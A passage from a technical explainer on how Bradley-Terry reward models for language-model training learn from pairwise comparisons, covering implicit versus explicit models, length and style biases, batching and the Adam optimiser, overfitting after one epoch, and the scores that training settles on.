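The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. It is often negative when they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, as with many synonyms. Rewarding one wording can therefore lower the score of another with the same meaning.

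Razin and colleagues proved this for one-token responses and a fixed backbone. An implicit model can fit its training data perfectly and still have an accuracy of exactly one half on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses, however long it trains. An explicit model can do better if its representations are well organised, because with enough training it correctly ranks every new pair that is ranked correctly by the direction separating the training pairs by the widest margin.

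### Tests with new wording

In the clearest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". The reward models were built from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training updated the backbone too. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

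Guessing would have given 0.5, so the implicit models had learned to score the wrong paraphrases higher. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference. But the test pairs reused only two paraphrases on each side, so the near-total reversal may partly reflect those particular phrases. The training responses differed in their opening words as well as their verdicts, which gave the models an easy surface cue.

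A broader test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons of chat responses and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to maths problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
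| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths result fits the theory best. Implicit models fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance level when the solutions came from another benchmark, while explicit models stayed accurate. However, the two benchmarks may differ in more than wording. The chat result is less clear. Explicit models stayed ahead on the reworded responses, but they lost 8.7 points after the rewording, while implicit models lost only 4.4. Razin and colleagues suggest that ordinary test pairs already differ from the training pairs mainly in wording, which would explain why implicit models were also behind on the original responses.

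Implicit models trained on chat were about ten points better than explicit ones on maths and code. Token overlap doesn't explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. So the finding doesn't show that either method is better overall. Implicit models depend more on particular words, so they do worse when the wording changes, but they can do as well or better when the subject changes.

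The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models couldn't write a single valid route, yet they picked the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for explicit models, so they evidently didn't need to write good responses to recognise them.

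Changes in wording also affect explicit reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should have left the ranking of the responses unchanged. Accuracy dropped substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Under the update formula, a comparison changes the scores of two paraphrases by similar amounts only to the extent that the backbone represents them similarly, and this result suggests that backbones often represent paraphrases differently.

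### When the backbone also changes

If training also changes the backbone, the formula gains a second term. Let $J'$ be the matrix of slopes for the third response, defined like $J_c$ and $J_r$ in the previous section. For a small step,

$$\Delta r' \approx \eta(1 - p)\left[h' \cdot \Delta h + (J'^{\top} w) \cdot \left((J_c - J_r)^{\top} w\right)\right]$$

The first term is the same as for a fixed backbone. The second also measures similarity, but it compares how the responses' scores change when the backbone's parameters change. Training on one text can therefore change the score of another with a quite different representation, if the same parameters influence both scores.

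The head's weights appear twice in the second term, so the term is zero when the weights are zero. The first step in the example of length and correctness would therefore have the same effect even with a trainable backbone. As the weights grow, the term can become important, and nobody has a simple description of it because it depends on the details of the network. Razin and colleagues argue that it doesn't cancel the effects they derived for a fixed backbone, since they trained every parameter in their experiments and the results still matched the main predictions. This is good evidence for the overall pattern, but it doesn't show that the simple formula accurately predicts individual score changes.

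Tomihari splits the updates of language models in reinforcement learning into the same two parts and argues that the second is essential. When most representations point in similar directions, the first part affects most texts similarly, so finer distinctions have to come from changes in the backbone. The same argument could apply to reward models, which Tomihari didn't test.

Researchers can prove more about much simpler networks. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of $d$ random numbers. The true reward depends on only one hidden combination of those numbers, called a single index. The first layer acts as the backbone and starts with random weights, which contain no information about this combination. They proved that, under their assumptions, training aligns a constant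 fraction of the first layer's units with the hidden combination. The number of steps this takes grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent that depends on the shape of the reward function.

Training in this analysis gives more weight to high-reward examples. Higuchi and colleagues found that this weighting can be fairly strong without preventing the network from finding the hidden combination, and that the limit on its strength doesn't depend on $d$. They caution that weighting too strongly at the start would make the network concentrate on a few misleading examples.

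The result shows that a network can learn the feature that determines reward, instead of only reweighting features it already has. But it concerns noisy numerical rewards and a squared loss, not pairwise comparisons. The inputs are also independent random numbers, so no other feature is correlated with the one that determines reward. In real text, longer answers often contain more useful information, so a network could learn to score either length or usefulness from the same labels.

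### Length and other surface features

Length is easy to learn because nearly every pair differs in it, so small pushes from many comparisons add up. Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs, each time by one unit of length, and the model starts with equal scores. The net push on the length weight is (60 − 40) × 0.5 = 10. A feature that differs by one unit in only five pairs, and decides all five, gets a push of 2.5, so the length weight grows four times as fast even though length is a less reliable predictor. If length were the only feature, its weight would stop growing once the model predicted that the longer response wins 60% of the time.

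In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found this sort of amplification in reward models based on Llama 7B. They used three datasets: answers to general questions from WebGPT, technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues from RLCD, which generates preferences automatically. For each prompt, they generated eight responses and measured the correlation between length and score. They also tried two changes to the training data. One removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The other added pairs in which a response to the prompt beats a response to an unrelated prompt.

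| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, unrelated pairs added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, unrelated pairs added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |

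In WebGPT, longer responses won only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the correlation between length and score was strongest there. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often nearly removed the correlation on two datasets, which shows that the models had learned it from the comparisons. Balancing also reduced accuracy, perhaps partly because it left fewer pairs to train on. On RLCD the correlation survived, so equal numbers of wins don't guarantee that a model ignores length. The winning responses may still have had more of other features that go with length.

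Singhal and colleagues then followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. Most score gaps stayed close to zero. In pairs with large gaps, the model usually favoured the longer response, as it did in the pairs it confidently ranked wrong. Each wrongly ranked pair of this kind has a large prediction error, so training on it strongly counters the preference for length, but there were too few such pairs to remove that preference.

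A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether length itself raises the score, since better answers may be longer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with school maths problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer with two versions of the same correct answer, a concise one averaging 171 words and a wordier one averaging about 477. A model that scored only correctness would prefer both versions to the incorrect answer equally often. All five reward models failed this test. The oldest design favoured the wordy version, while several newer models penalised it, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer. Developers had selected the newer models' training data to discourage a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The second comparison in the two-feature example had the same effect on a small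 scale.

The researchers could largely correct the problem without retraining. They subtracted the average representation of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones, then removed the resulting direction from every representation before the head computed a score. This narrowed the difference between the two versions without reducing accuracy on the concise answers. Length therefore lies roughly along one direction of the representation, and repeated updates to a linear head can easily pick up such a feature. The method also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. It worked poorly for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, so not every bias lies roughly along one direction.

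Reward models can learn much more trivial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases related to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

Some preference for length may be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour more detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them. A developer who removes all effect of length from the scores could remove part of what annotators wanted. The underlying difficulty, as Lamparth and colleagues describe it, is that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so the data may not distinguish a feature people value from one that merely accompanies it.

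Suppressing one such feature can also give others more influence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model with an added penalty for length. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the drop in correct answers. The penalty had lowered the reward for length but left the reward model's other preferences in place, and the language model shifted toward a confident tone instead.

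## Batches, optimisers and repeated passes over the data

In the formulas so far, each comparison changes the parameters by a fixed multiple of its gradient. In practice, each training step usually combines the gradients from dozens or hundreds of comparisons, and an optimiser called Adam then rescales the result. The size of a step therefore depends only loosely on how surprising the comparisons were, but surprise still determines how much each comparison counts relative to the others in its batch.

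### Averaging over a batch

The training program scores every pair in a batch with the same parameters and averages the losses, as the sample code given by Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, does in one line. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1 - p_i)\,\nabla_\theta d_i$$

The order of pairs within a batch doesn't affect the result, unlike the order of games in Elo's method, but the order of the batches does.

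Suppose a batch contains four pairs with prediction errors of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward gap is equally sensitive to the parameters in each. The errors add up to 1.5, so the first pair contributes 60% of the sum of the gradient magnitudes. If the batch also contained four more pairs with errors of 0.9, the first pair's share would fall to 18%, even though its error is unchanged.

Each pair's share of the total gradient weight also changes as the model becomes more confident. If three pairs have reward gaps of 3, 1 and −1, the misranked pair has 70% of the weight. If training doubles all three gaps, its share rises to 88%. Late in training, most of a step can therefore come from pairs that the model ranks against their labels, including mislabelled ones.

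### How Adam rescales the gradient

Plain gradient descent multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that also keeps two running averages for each parameter. One tracks the gradient $g$ and the other tracks its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)g^2$$

The default values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so at step $t$ Adam divides them by $1 - \beta_1^t$ and $1 - \beta_2^t$. With the corrected values $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$, the update is

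$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ by 10, so the step stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023) points out that this cancellation is exact only if the factor is constant over all steps and $\epsilon$ is zero. Summing the losses in a batch instead of averaging them therefore makes almost no difference under Adam, whereas under plain gradient descent it would make the steps $B$ times as large.

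The effect is clearest at Adam's first step, when $\hat{m}$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ equals its size, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly $\alpha$. In the sky example, plain gradient descent moved the scores 2.2 times as far for the unexpected label as for the expected one. Adam's first step would move them equally far for either label, and only the direction would differ.

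The size of later steps depends on how consistent the gradients are. If a parameter's gradient is the same in every batch, each step has size $\alpha$. If the gradient keeps its size but its sign is random, the typical step is about $0.23\alpha$, and the steps tend to cancel over time. Kingma and Ba call the ratio $\hat{m}/\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ a signal-to-noise ratio and note that it usually shrinks near an optimum. This fits the earlier result that the gradients from expected and unexpected labels cancel on average for an accurate model. Near an optimum, Adam's steps become smaller even if many individual prediction errors are still large, because the gradients from different comparisons point in different directions.

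### When every prediction error falls tenfold

Suppose a parameter has had the same gradient for a long time, and then every prediction error falls to a tenth of its size while the sensitivities stay the same. Each pair's share of the batch gradient stays the same, but the total gradient is a tenth as large. The table shows the size of later steps under Adam's default settings, as a percentage of the step size before the fall.

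| Steps since the fall | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 10% | almost 100% |

Adam's steps shrink and then recover because its two running averages adjust at different speeds. When gradients become smaller, the average gradient takes a few dozen steps to reach its new level, but the average squared gradient takes thousands. Until the second average has adjusted, Adam divides the new, small gradients by a number that still reflects the old, large ones.

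Many reward models don't train for that long. Xie and colleagues' 80,000 comparisons make about 310 batches of 256. In a run of 500 steps where the prediction errors fell tenfold halfway through, the last step would be only 15% of the original size. Adam therefore cancels out a factor that scales the gradient throughout training, but its steps still shrink when prediction errors fall during a short run. A lower $\beta_2$ shortens the delay. At 0.95, the steps would be back to 79% of their original size 100 steps after the errors fell.

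Xie and colleagues trained their own models with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam. Momentum keeps a running average of the gradient but, unlike Adam, doesn't divide it by its typical size, so the steps grow or shrink with the overall scale of the gradients. This may help explain why NormBT did so badly without its running average of the distance. Adam would have cancelled a constant error in the scale and part of a slow drift.

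### Clipping and learning-rate schedules

Gradient clipping scales any batch gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 4 is shortened to 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, so the first goes from eight times as long as the second to twice as long. Clipping therefore reduces the relative influence of batches whose labels disagree unusually strongly with the model's predictions, but it scales the gradient of every pair in a clipped batch by the same factor.

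Under Adam, gradient clipping matters mainly when it affects some batches and not others. If every batch's gradient exceeds the limit, halving the limit halves every clipped gradient, and Adam's rescaling cancels the change.

A learning-rate schedule changes $\alpha$ during training in a way that doesn't depend on the data. Ouyang and colleagues started their reward model at $9 \times 10^{-6}$ and lowered the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. The same gradient, with the same running averages, would change the parameters ten times as much at the start as at the end. Many schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero so that the first steps have little effect while Adam's averages rest on only a few batches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used 50 warmup steps for its reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri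 and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a constant rate and no warmup, which is closer to Elo's constant K-factor.

If two pairs in a batch have the same sensitivity, the one with twice the prediction error contributes twice as much to the gradient. Clipping and the schedule don't change that ratio. Adam scales each parameter separately, which can change the direction of the step, but it applies the same scaling to every pair in the batch.

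Adam's step size is only loosely proportional to the current batch's gradient. If one batch has a gradient three times the usual size, Adam's next step grows by only about 20%, because the running average gives the new batch a weight of one tenth. The rest of that batch's influence is spread over the following steps.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

The pairs from a ranking of several responses can be kept in the same batch or spread across batches. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs each. When they shuffled all the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons more closely but predicted new ones less well.

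"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" attributes the overfitting seen with shuffled pairs to repetition. In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response appears in $K - 1$ pairs, so shuffling the pairs can spread the same text over as many as eight separate updates when $K = 9$. The model already tended to overfit after one pass over the data, and shuffling repeated much of the data within that pass.

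Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element stopped the model from overfitting and considerably improved its accuracy and loss on validation data. Grouping also saved computation. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so scoring each pair separately would mean processing 72 responses, whereas scoring them together means processing only nine.

In a model with one stored number per response, the combined push on a score is the response's wins minus its expected wins, divided by the number of pairs. If four responses start with equal scores, each has 1.5 expected wins from its three comparisons. The best one wins all three, so its push is $1.5/6 = 0.25$. The others, with two, one and zero wins, get 0.083, −0.083 and −0.25. All four pushes are calculated from the scores before the update, as if a chess federation rated a whole tournament at once.

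Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt the same total weight. A comparison from a ranking of four responses (6 pairs) then has six times the weight of one from a ranking of nine (36 pairs). Lambert explains that without this division, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss.

Grouping was designed for rankings, and the many current datasets with only one pair per prompt don't need it. Recent projects with several responses per prompt limit repetition in different ways. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, still follows Ouyang and colleagues. It puts all the responses to a prompt in one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches, which loses some comparisons but ensures that no response appears in two batches. Aouad and colleagues generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300 pairs per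 prompt, so each response appears in only one comparison.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) instead left out pairs that were implied by other pairs. Its reward model learned from scientists who had each rated five hypotheses. If a scientist preferred the first hypothesis to the second and the second to the third, the preference for the first over the third was already implied. With such pairs included, accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on test data. The extra pairs added no information about the scientist's ratings, but they exposed the model to the same texts again. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found, although it doesn't show whether putting the pairs in one batch would have worked as well as leaving them out.

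### Overfitting after one pass

An epoch is one pass over the training data, and Lambert describes training for a single epoch as the most common practice for reward models. A large network can easily memorise preference labels, because 80,000 labels hold at most 80,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes, while the network has millions or billions of parameters.

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and drew noisy labels from it with the Bradley-Terry formula. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The loss on test data began to rise after one or two epochs.

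Zhu and colleagues blame comparisons that occur too rarely, and illustrate this with a table of three scores. The true score is 1 for item A and 0 for items B and C. The data compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. There is a 27% chance that C wins its only comparison. If it does, raising C's score relative to A's always fits that result better, so C's score keeps rising with further training and eventually passes A's.

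Stopping early avoids this. Starting from equal scores, one gradient step on the whole dataset changes each item's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A would beat B about 731 times and lose to C once, so its wins minus losses would be about +461. B's would be about −462 and C's +1. The single step leaves C close to the average, which is reasonable for an item with only one result. With many more steps, the model would treat that result as certain.

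This explanation is exact for a table of scores but only suggestive for a neural network, where comparisons share parameters. The experiment with language models confirmed that test loss rises, but didn't establish that rare comparisons were the cause. Zhu and colleagues say that bias in the data might contribute in addition to noise. Their remedy gradually replaces the original labels with the model's predicted probabilities.

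Later evidence for stopping after one epoch varies in strength. *RLBFF* (2025) states that Bradley-Terry models are known to overfit after one epoch, but it cites earlier work, including that of Zhu and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because its developers tried training a 72-billion-parameter reward model for longer and got the best results from one epoch. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also found one epoch best for reward models.

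Malik and colleagues found that longer training sometimes helps. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, varying the learning rate, base model and data. They picked the model with the highest benchmark score for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. Reward models trained for more than one epoch were not inherently worse for reinforcement learning. Some of the differences between one and two epochs could be luck, because the researchers picked the models by score, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that a second epoch does harm.

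Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Zhu and colleagues tracked test loss, while Malik and colleagues compared accuracy. Singhal and colleagues also looked at accuracy and saw no significant fall after five epochs. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly and the two reward scores in every pair differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every difference, accuracy is still 70% but the loss rises to 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every pair a probability of one half.

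An overconfident model of this kind would still choose the same response in best-of-N sampling, but the larger gaps between rewards could matter in reinforcement learning. Overfitting can also affect accuracy, as it did for the model trained on scientists' ratings, which had poor test accuracy.

### Settings in recent reward models

Recent reward models have fairly similar published settings. The table includes Ouyang and colleagues' model for comparison, along with *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which studies how to score unfinished responses.

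| Source | Parameters | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs | 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72 billion | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 256 | 1 |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | 8 billion | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 1 |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | up to 8 billion | $10^{-5}$ | 32 | 1 |
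| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | $10^{-5}$ | 600 pairs | 1 |

*RLBFF* falls in the same range, with learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and batches of 128 responses. Malik and colleagues tried rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained for two epochs instead of the usual one, at a rate of $10^{-5}$. The paper still describes this as limited training, chosen to reduce the risk that the model would learn brittle patterns.

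Larger models often get lower learning rates, but not always. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* used $10^{-5}$ even for a model with 32 billion parameters. The exact value may not matter much, since Aouad and colleagues found that a wide range of rates worked in their experiments.

These rates are much smaller than the 0.5 in the sky example or the 0.06 to 0.23 that correspond to chess K-factors, but they measure something different. In Elo's formula, the rate multiplies the prediction error. Under Adam, it is roughly the most that one step can change a single parameter, however large the prediction errors are. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, 500 steps can change a parameter by at most about 0.005. The scores can still change substantially because each step changes millions or billions of parameters.

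## What scores the updates settle on

Over many updates, the score changes from different comparisons partly cancel, and the scores settle where the changes cancel completely, if such a point exists. In a table of scores, that point depends only on wins and losses, but in a reward model it also depends on the features the network represents and on which responses the developers chose to compare.

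### Balance in a table of scores

In a table with one free number per item, the combined push on an item's score is its observed wins minus its predicted wins, as it was for rankings in a batch. The push is zero for every item when

$$W_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it was compared with item $j$. The loss is convex, so any scores that satisfy these equations minimize it and are therefore maximum likelihood scores.

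If A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, the predicted probability that A wins must be 0.75, which requires a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If A wins all 4, the predicted probability would have to be 1, but $\sigma(d)$ is below 1 for every finite gap $d$, so the gap keeps growing, as it did in the sky example.

With more than two items, the predicted wins only have to match each item's total, not its record against each opponent. Suppose A beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beat C in 3 of 4, and A and C each won 2 of their 4. A has five wins, B four and C three, and the updates settle on scores of 0.34, 0 and −0.34. These scores predict that A beats B 58% of the time and C 67% of the time, although A's actual records were 75% and 50%. The two errors cancel in A's total, so the updates don't correct them.

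### When the solution is unique

A table of comparisons has a finite solution, unique apart from a constant added to every score, exactly when each group has at least one win over the other for every way of splitting the items into two groups. If no comparison crosses between two groups, adding the same amount to every score in one group doesn't change the predictions for any comparison in the data, so the gap between the groups is arbitrary. If one group won every comparison between them, raising all of that group's scores by the same amount always lowers the loss, so there is no finite solution.

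With equal K-factors, Elo's update fixes the constant by accident, because the average rating stays where the federation started it.

A leaderboard of language models meets the condition easily. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes Chatbot Arena data with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, because each response is compared once, with one other response. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons. The typical dataset also fails the condition in both ways, since no comparison connects one pair to another, and within each pair one response won every time. Fitting a separate score to each response would give an infinite gap within each pair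 and an arbitrary gap between pairs.

### How features supply a common scale

A reward model avoids this by computing scores from shared features. Suppose 400 prompts each have one correct and one wrong answer that are otherwise alike, and annotators prefer the correct answer for 300 of them. A model with a single weight on correctness learns to score each correct answer $\ln 3$ higher than the wrong one, even though each answer appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1973 and compare it to a sports analyst estimating a new team's ability from its composition and funding.

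For a score head on a fixed backbone, the balance condition becomes

$$\sum_i (1 - p_i)\,\Delta h_i = 0$$

For each entry of the representation, the total over the chosen responses then equals the total the model predicts. The weights have a unique finite solution when every set of weights other than all zeros would score the rejected response higher than the chosen one in at least one pair.

Features that both responses in a pair share drop out of $\Delta h$. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the data can't determine the weight on anything that depends on the prompt alone, such as whether it is about cooking or algebra. The network scores responses to all prompts in the same unit, so a gap of 1.10 means odds of 3 to 1 for every prompt, but the comparisons don't set a common zero. The fifth assumption in the comparison with Elo, that the gap between any two scores has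 a meaning, therefore holds within a prompt but not between prompts. If a recipe scores 2 and a proof scores 1, the difference may reflect only the network's starting weights. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would set a common zero, and Sun and colleagues argue that developers should collect them.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a network's predictions approach the true preference probabilities as the data grow, if the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding. Their bound on the error falls roughly as $n^{-s/(s+k)}$ for $n$ comparisons and an embedding of $k$ numbers. Smoother rewards have a larger $s$. With $s = 4$ and $k = 2{,}048$, halving the bound would take about $2^{513}$ times as many comparisons, so the theorem can't explain why 80,000 are often enough. A more likely reason is that annotators' preferences depend on a few directions that the pretrained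 backbone already represents.

### Separable data and the maximum margin

Data are separable when some setting of the parameters ranks every comparison correctly. At that setting, doubling the score head's weights doubles every score gap and lowers the loss, so the scores never settle. If the backbone is fixed and training uses plain gradient descent, the direction of the weights still settles.

When the gaps are large, the prediction error $1 - p$ is almost exactly $e^{-d}$. The error for a pair with a gap of 5 is about 148 times the error for a pair with a gap of 10, so nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps. The updates therefore mostly widen those gaps, and the weights turn toward the maximum-margin separator, the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length.

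The earlier example with length and correctness has this property. Its two comparisons had $\Delta h = (1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and one update on each left the model penalising length. The maximum-margin direction is $(0, 1)$, which ignores length. If training continues on both pairs, the weight on length settles near −0.23 while the weight on correctness grows without limit, so the length penalty remains but becomes relatively small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the two gradients added at each step, the weight on correctness is about 5.2 after 1,000 steps, 7.5 after 10,000 and 9.8 after 100,000.

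If the backbone is fixed, the comparisons may not be separable. With 4,096-entry representations and random labels, for example, a linear head has a 50% chance of ranking 8,192 comparisons perfectly and practically no chance with 80,000. Training the backbone as well removes that limit, but developers usually stop after one pass through the data, long before the weights could approach a limiting direction. The size of the score gaps therefore partly reflects when training stopped, as well as how strongly annotators felt.

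### Growing representations and the sum-to-zero penalty

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the weight vector's length stayed near 1, so larger scores had to come from the representations. As the distances between chosen and rejected representations grew, they also became more spread out, with some pairs ending up very far apart. Hong and colleagues call excessive spread in the lengths of representations the main source of over-optimisation, by which they mean that a reward model fits its training data better without improving on unfamiliar inputs.

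Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the average score in a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(r_{i,\text{chosen}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}}\right)\right)^2$$

The main experiment used 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels, so the researchers knew the "true" preference for any new response. They trained six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four random seeds, and tested them on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both at once.

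The penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in all the tests, but the gains on small models were slight. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With new prompts and new response models, $\tau$ rose from 0.507 to 0.521 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.5566 to 0.5573 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Hong and colleagues found that the advantage grew with model size.

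They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the Skywork comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. In the table, style favours the worse answer in "hard" pairs and the better answer in "easy" pairs.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
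| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The penalty made the model rely less on style, the same trade-off that NormBT and the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* produced. Hong and colleagues regard this as an improvement because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a reward model works for training a language model. The row without a penalty shows a published model that another group trained, so other training differences may explain part of the change.

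The result was more striking in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained with the penalised reward model ($\lambda = 0.001$) wrote responses averaging 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 with the ordinary one. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The reported 7% gain is relative, and amounts to 0.6 percentage points.

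It is unclear why the penalty works. Hong and colleagues explain that it restrains extreme individual scores, and the gradient they print is proportional to each response's own score. But that gradient would follow from penalising the average of the squared scores. The formula above penalises the square of the average score, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty, and the penalty pushes every score in a batch equally hard in the same direction. As written, it mostly fixes the additive constant that the comparisons leave free. It also weakly discourages different prompts from having different average scores, because those differences make the averages of random batches vary around zero. Neither effect directly limits the gaps.

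*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, with weights up to 0.1, but left regularisation out of its standard recipe.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

Suppose A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. If every pair meets equally often, each item wins half of its comparisons, so the updates balance only when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true probabilities. More data won't help, because every label will still have a prediction error of 0.5.

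Such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three annotators, who rank the responses C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

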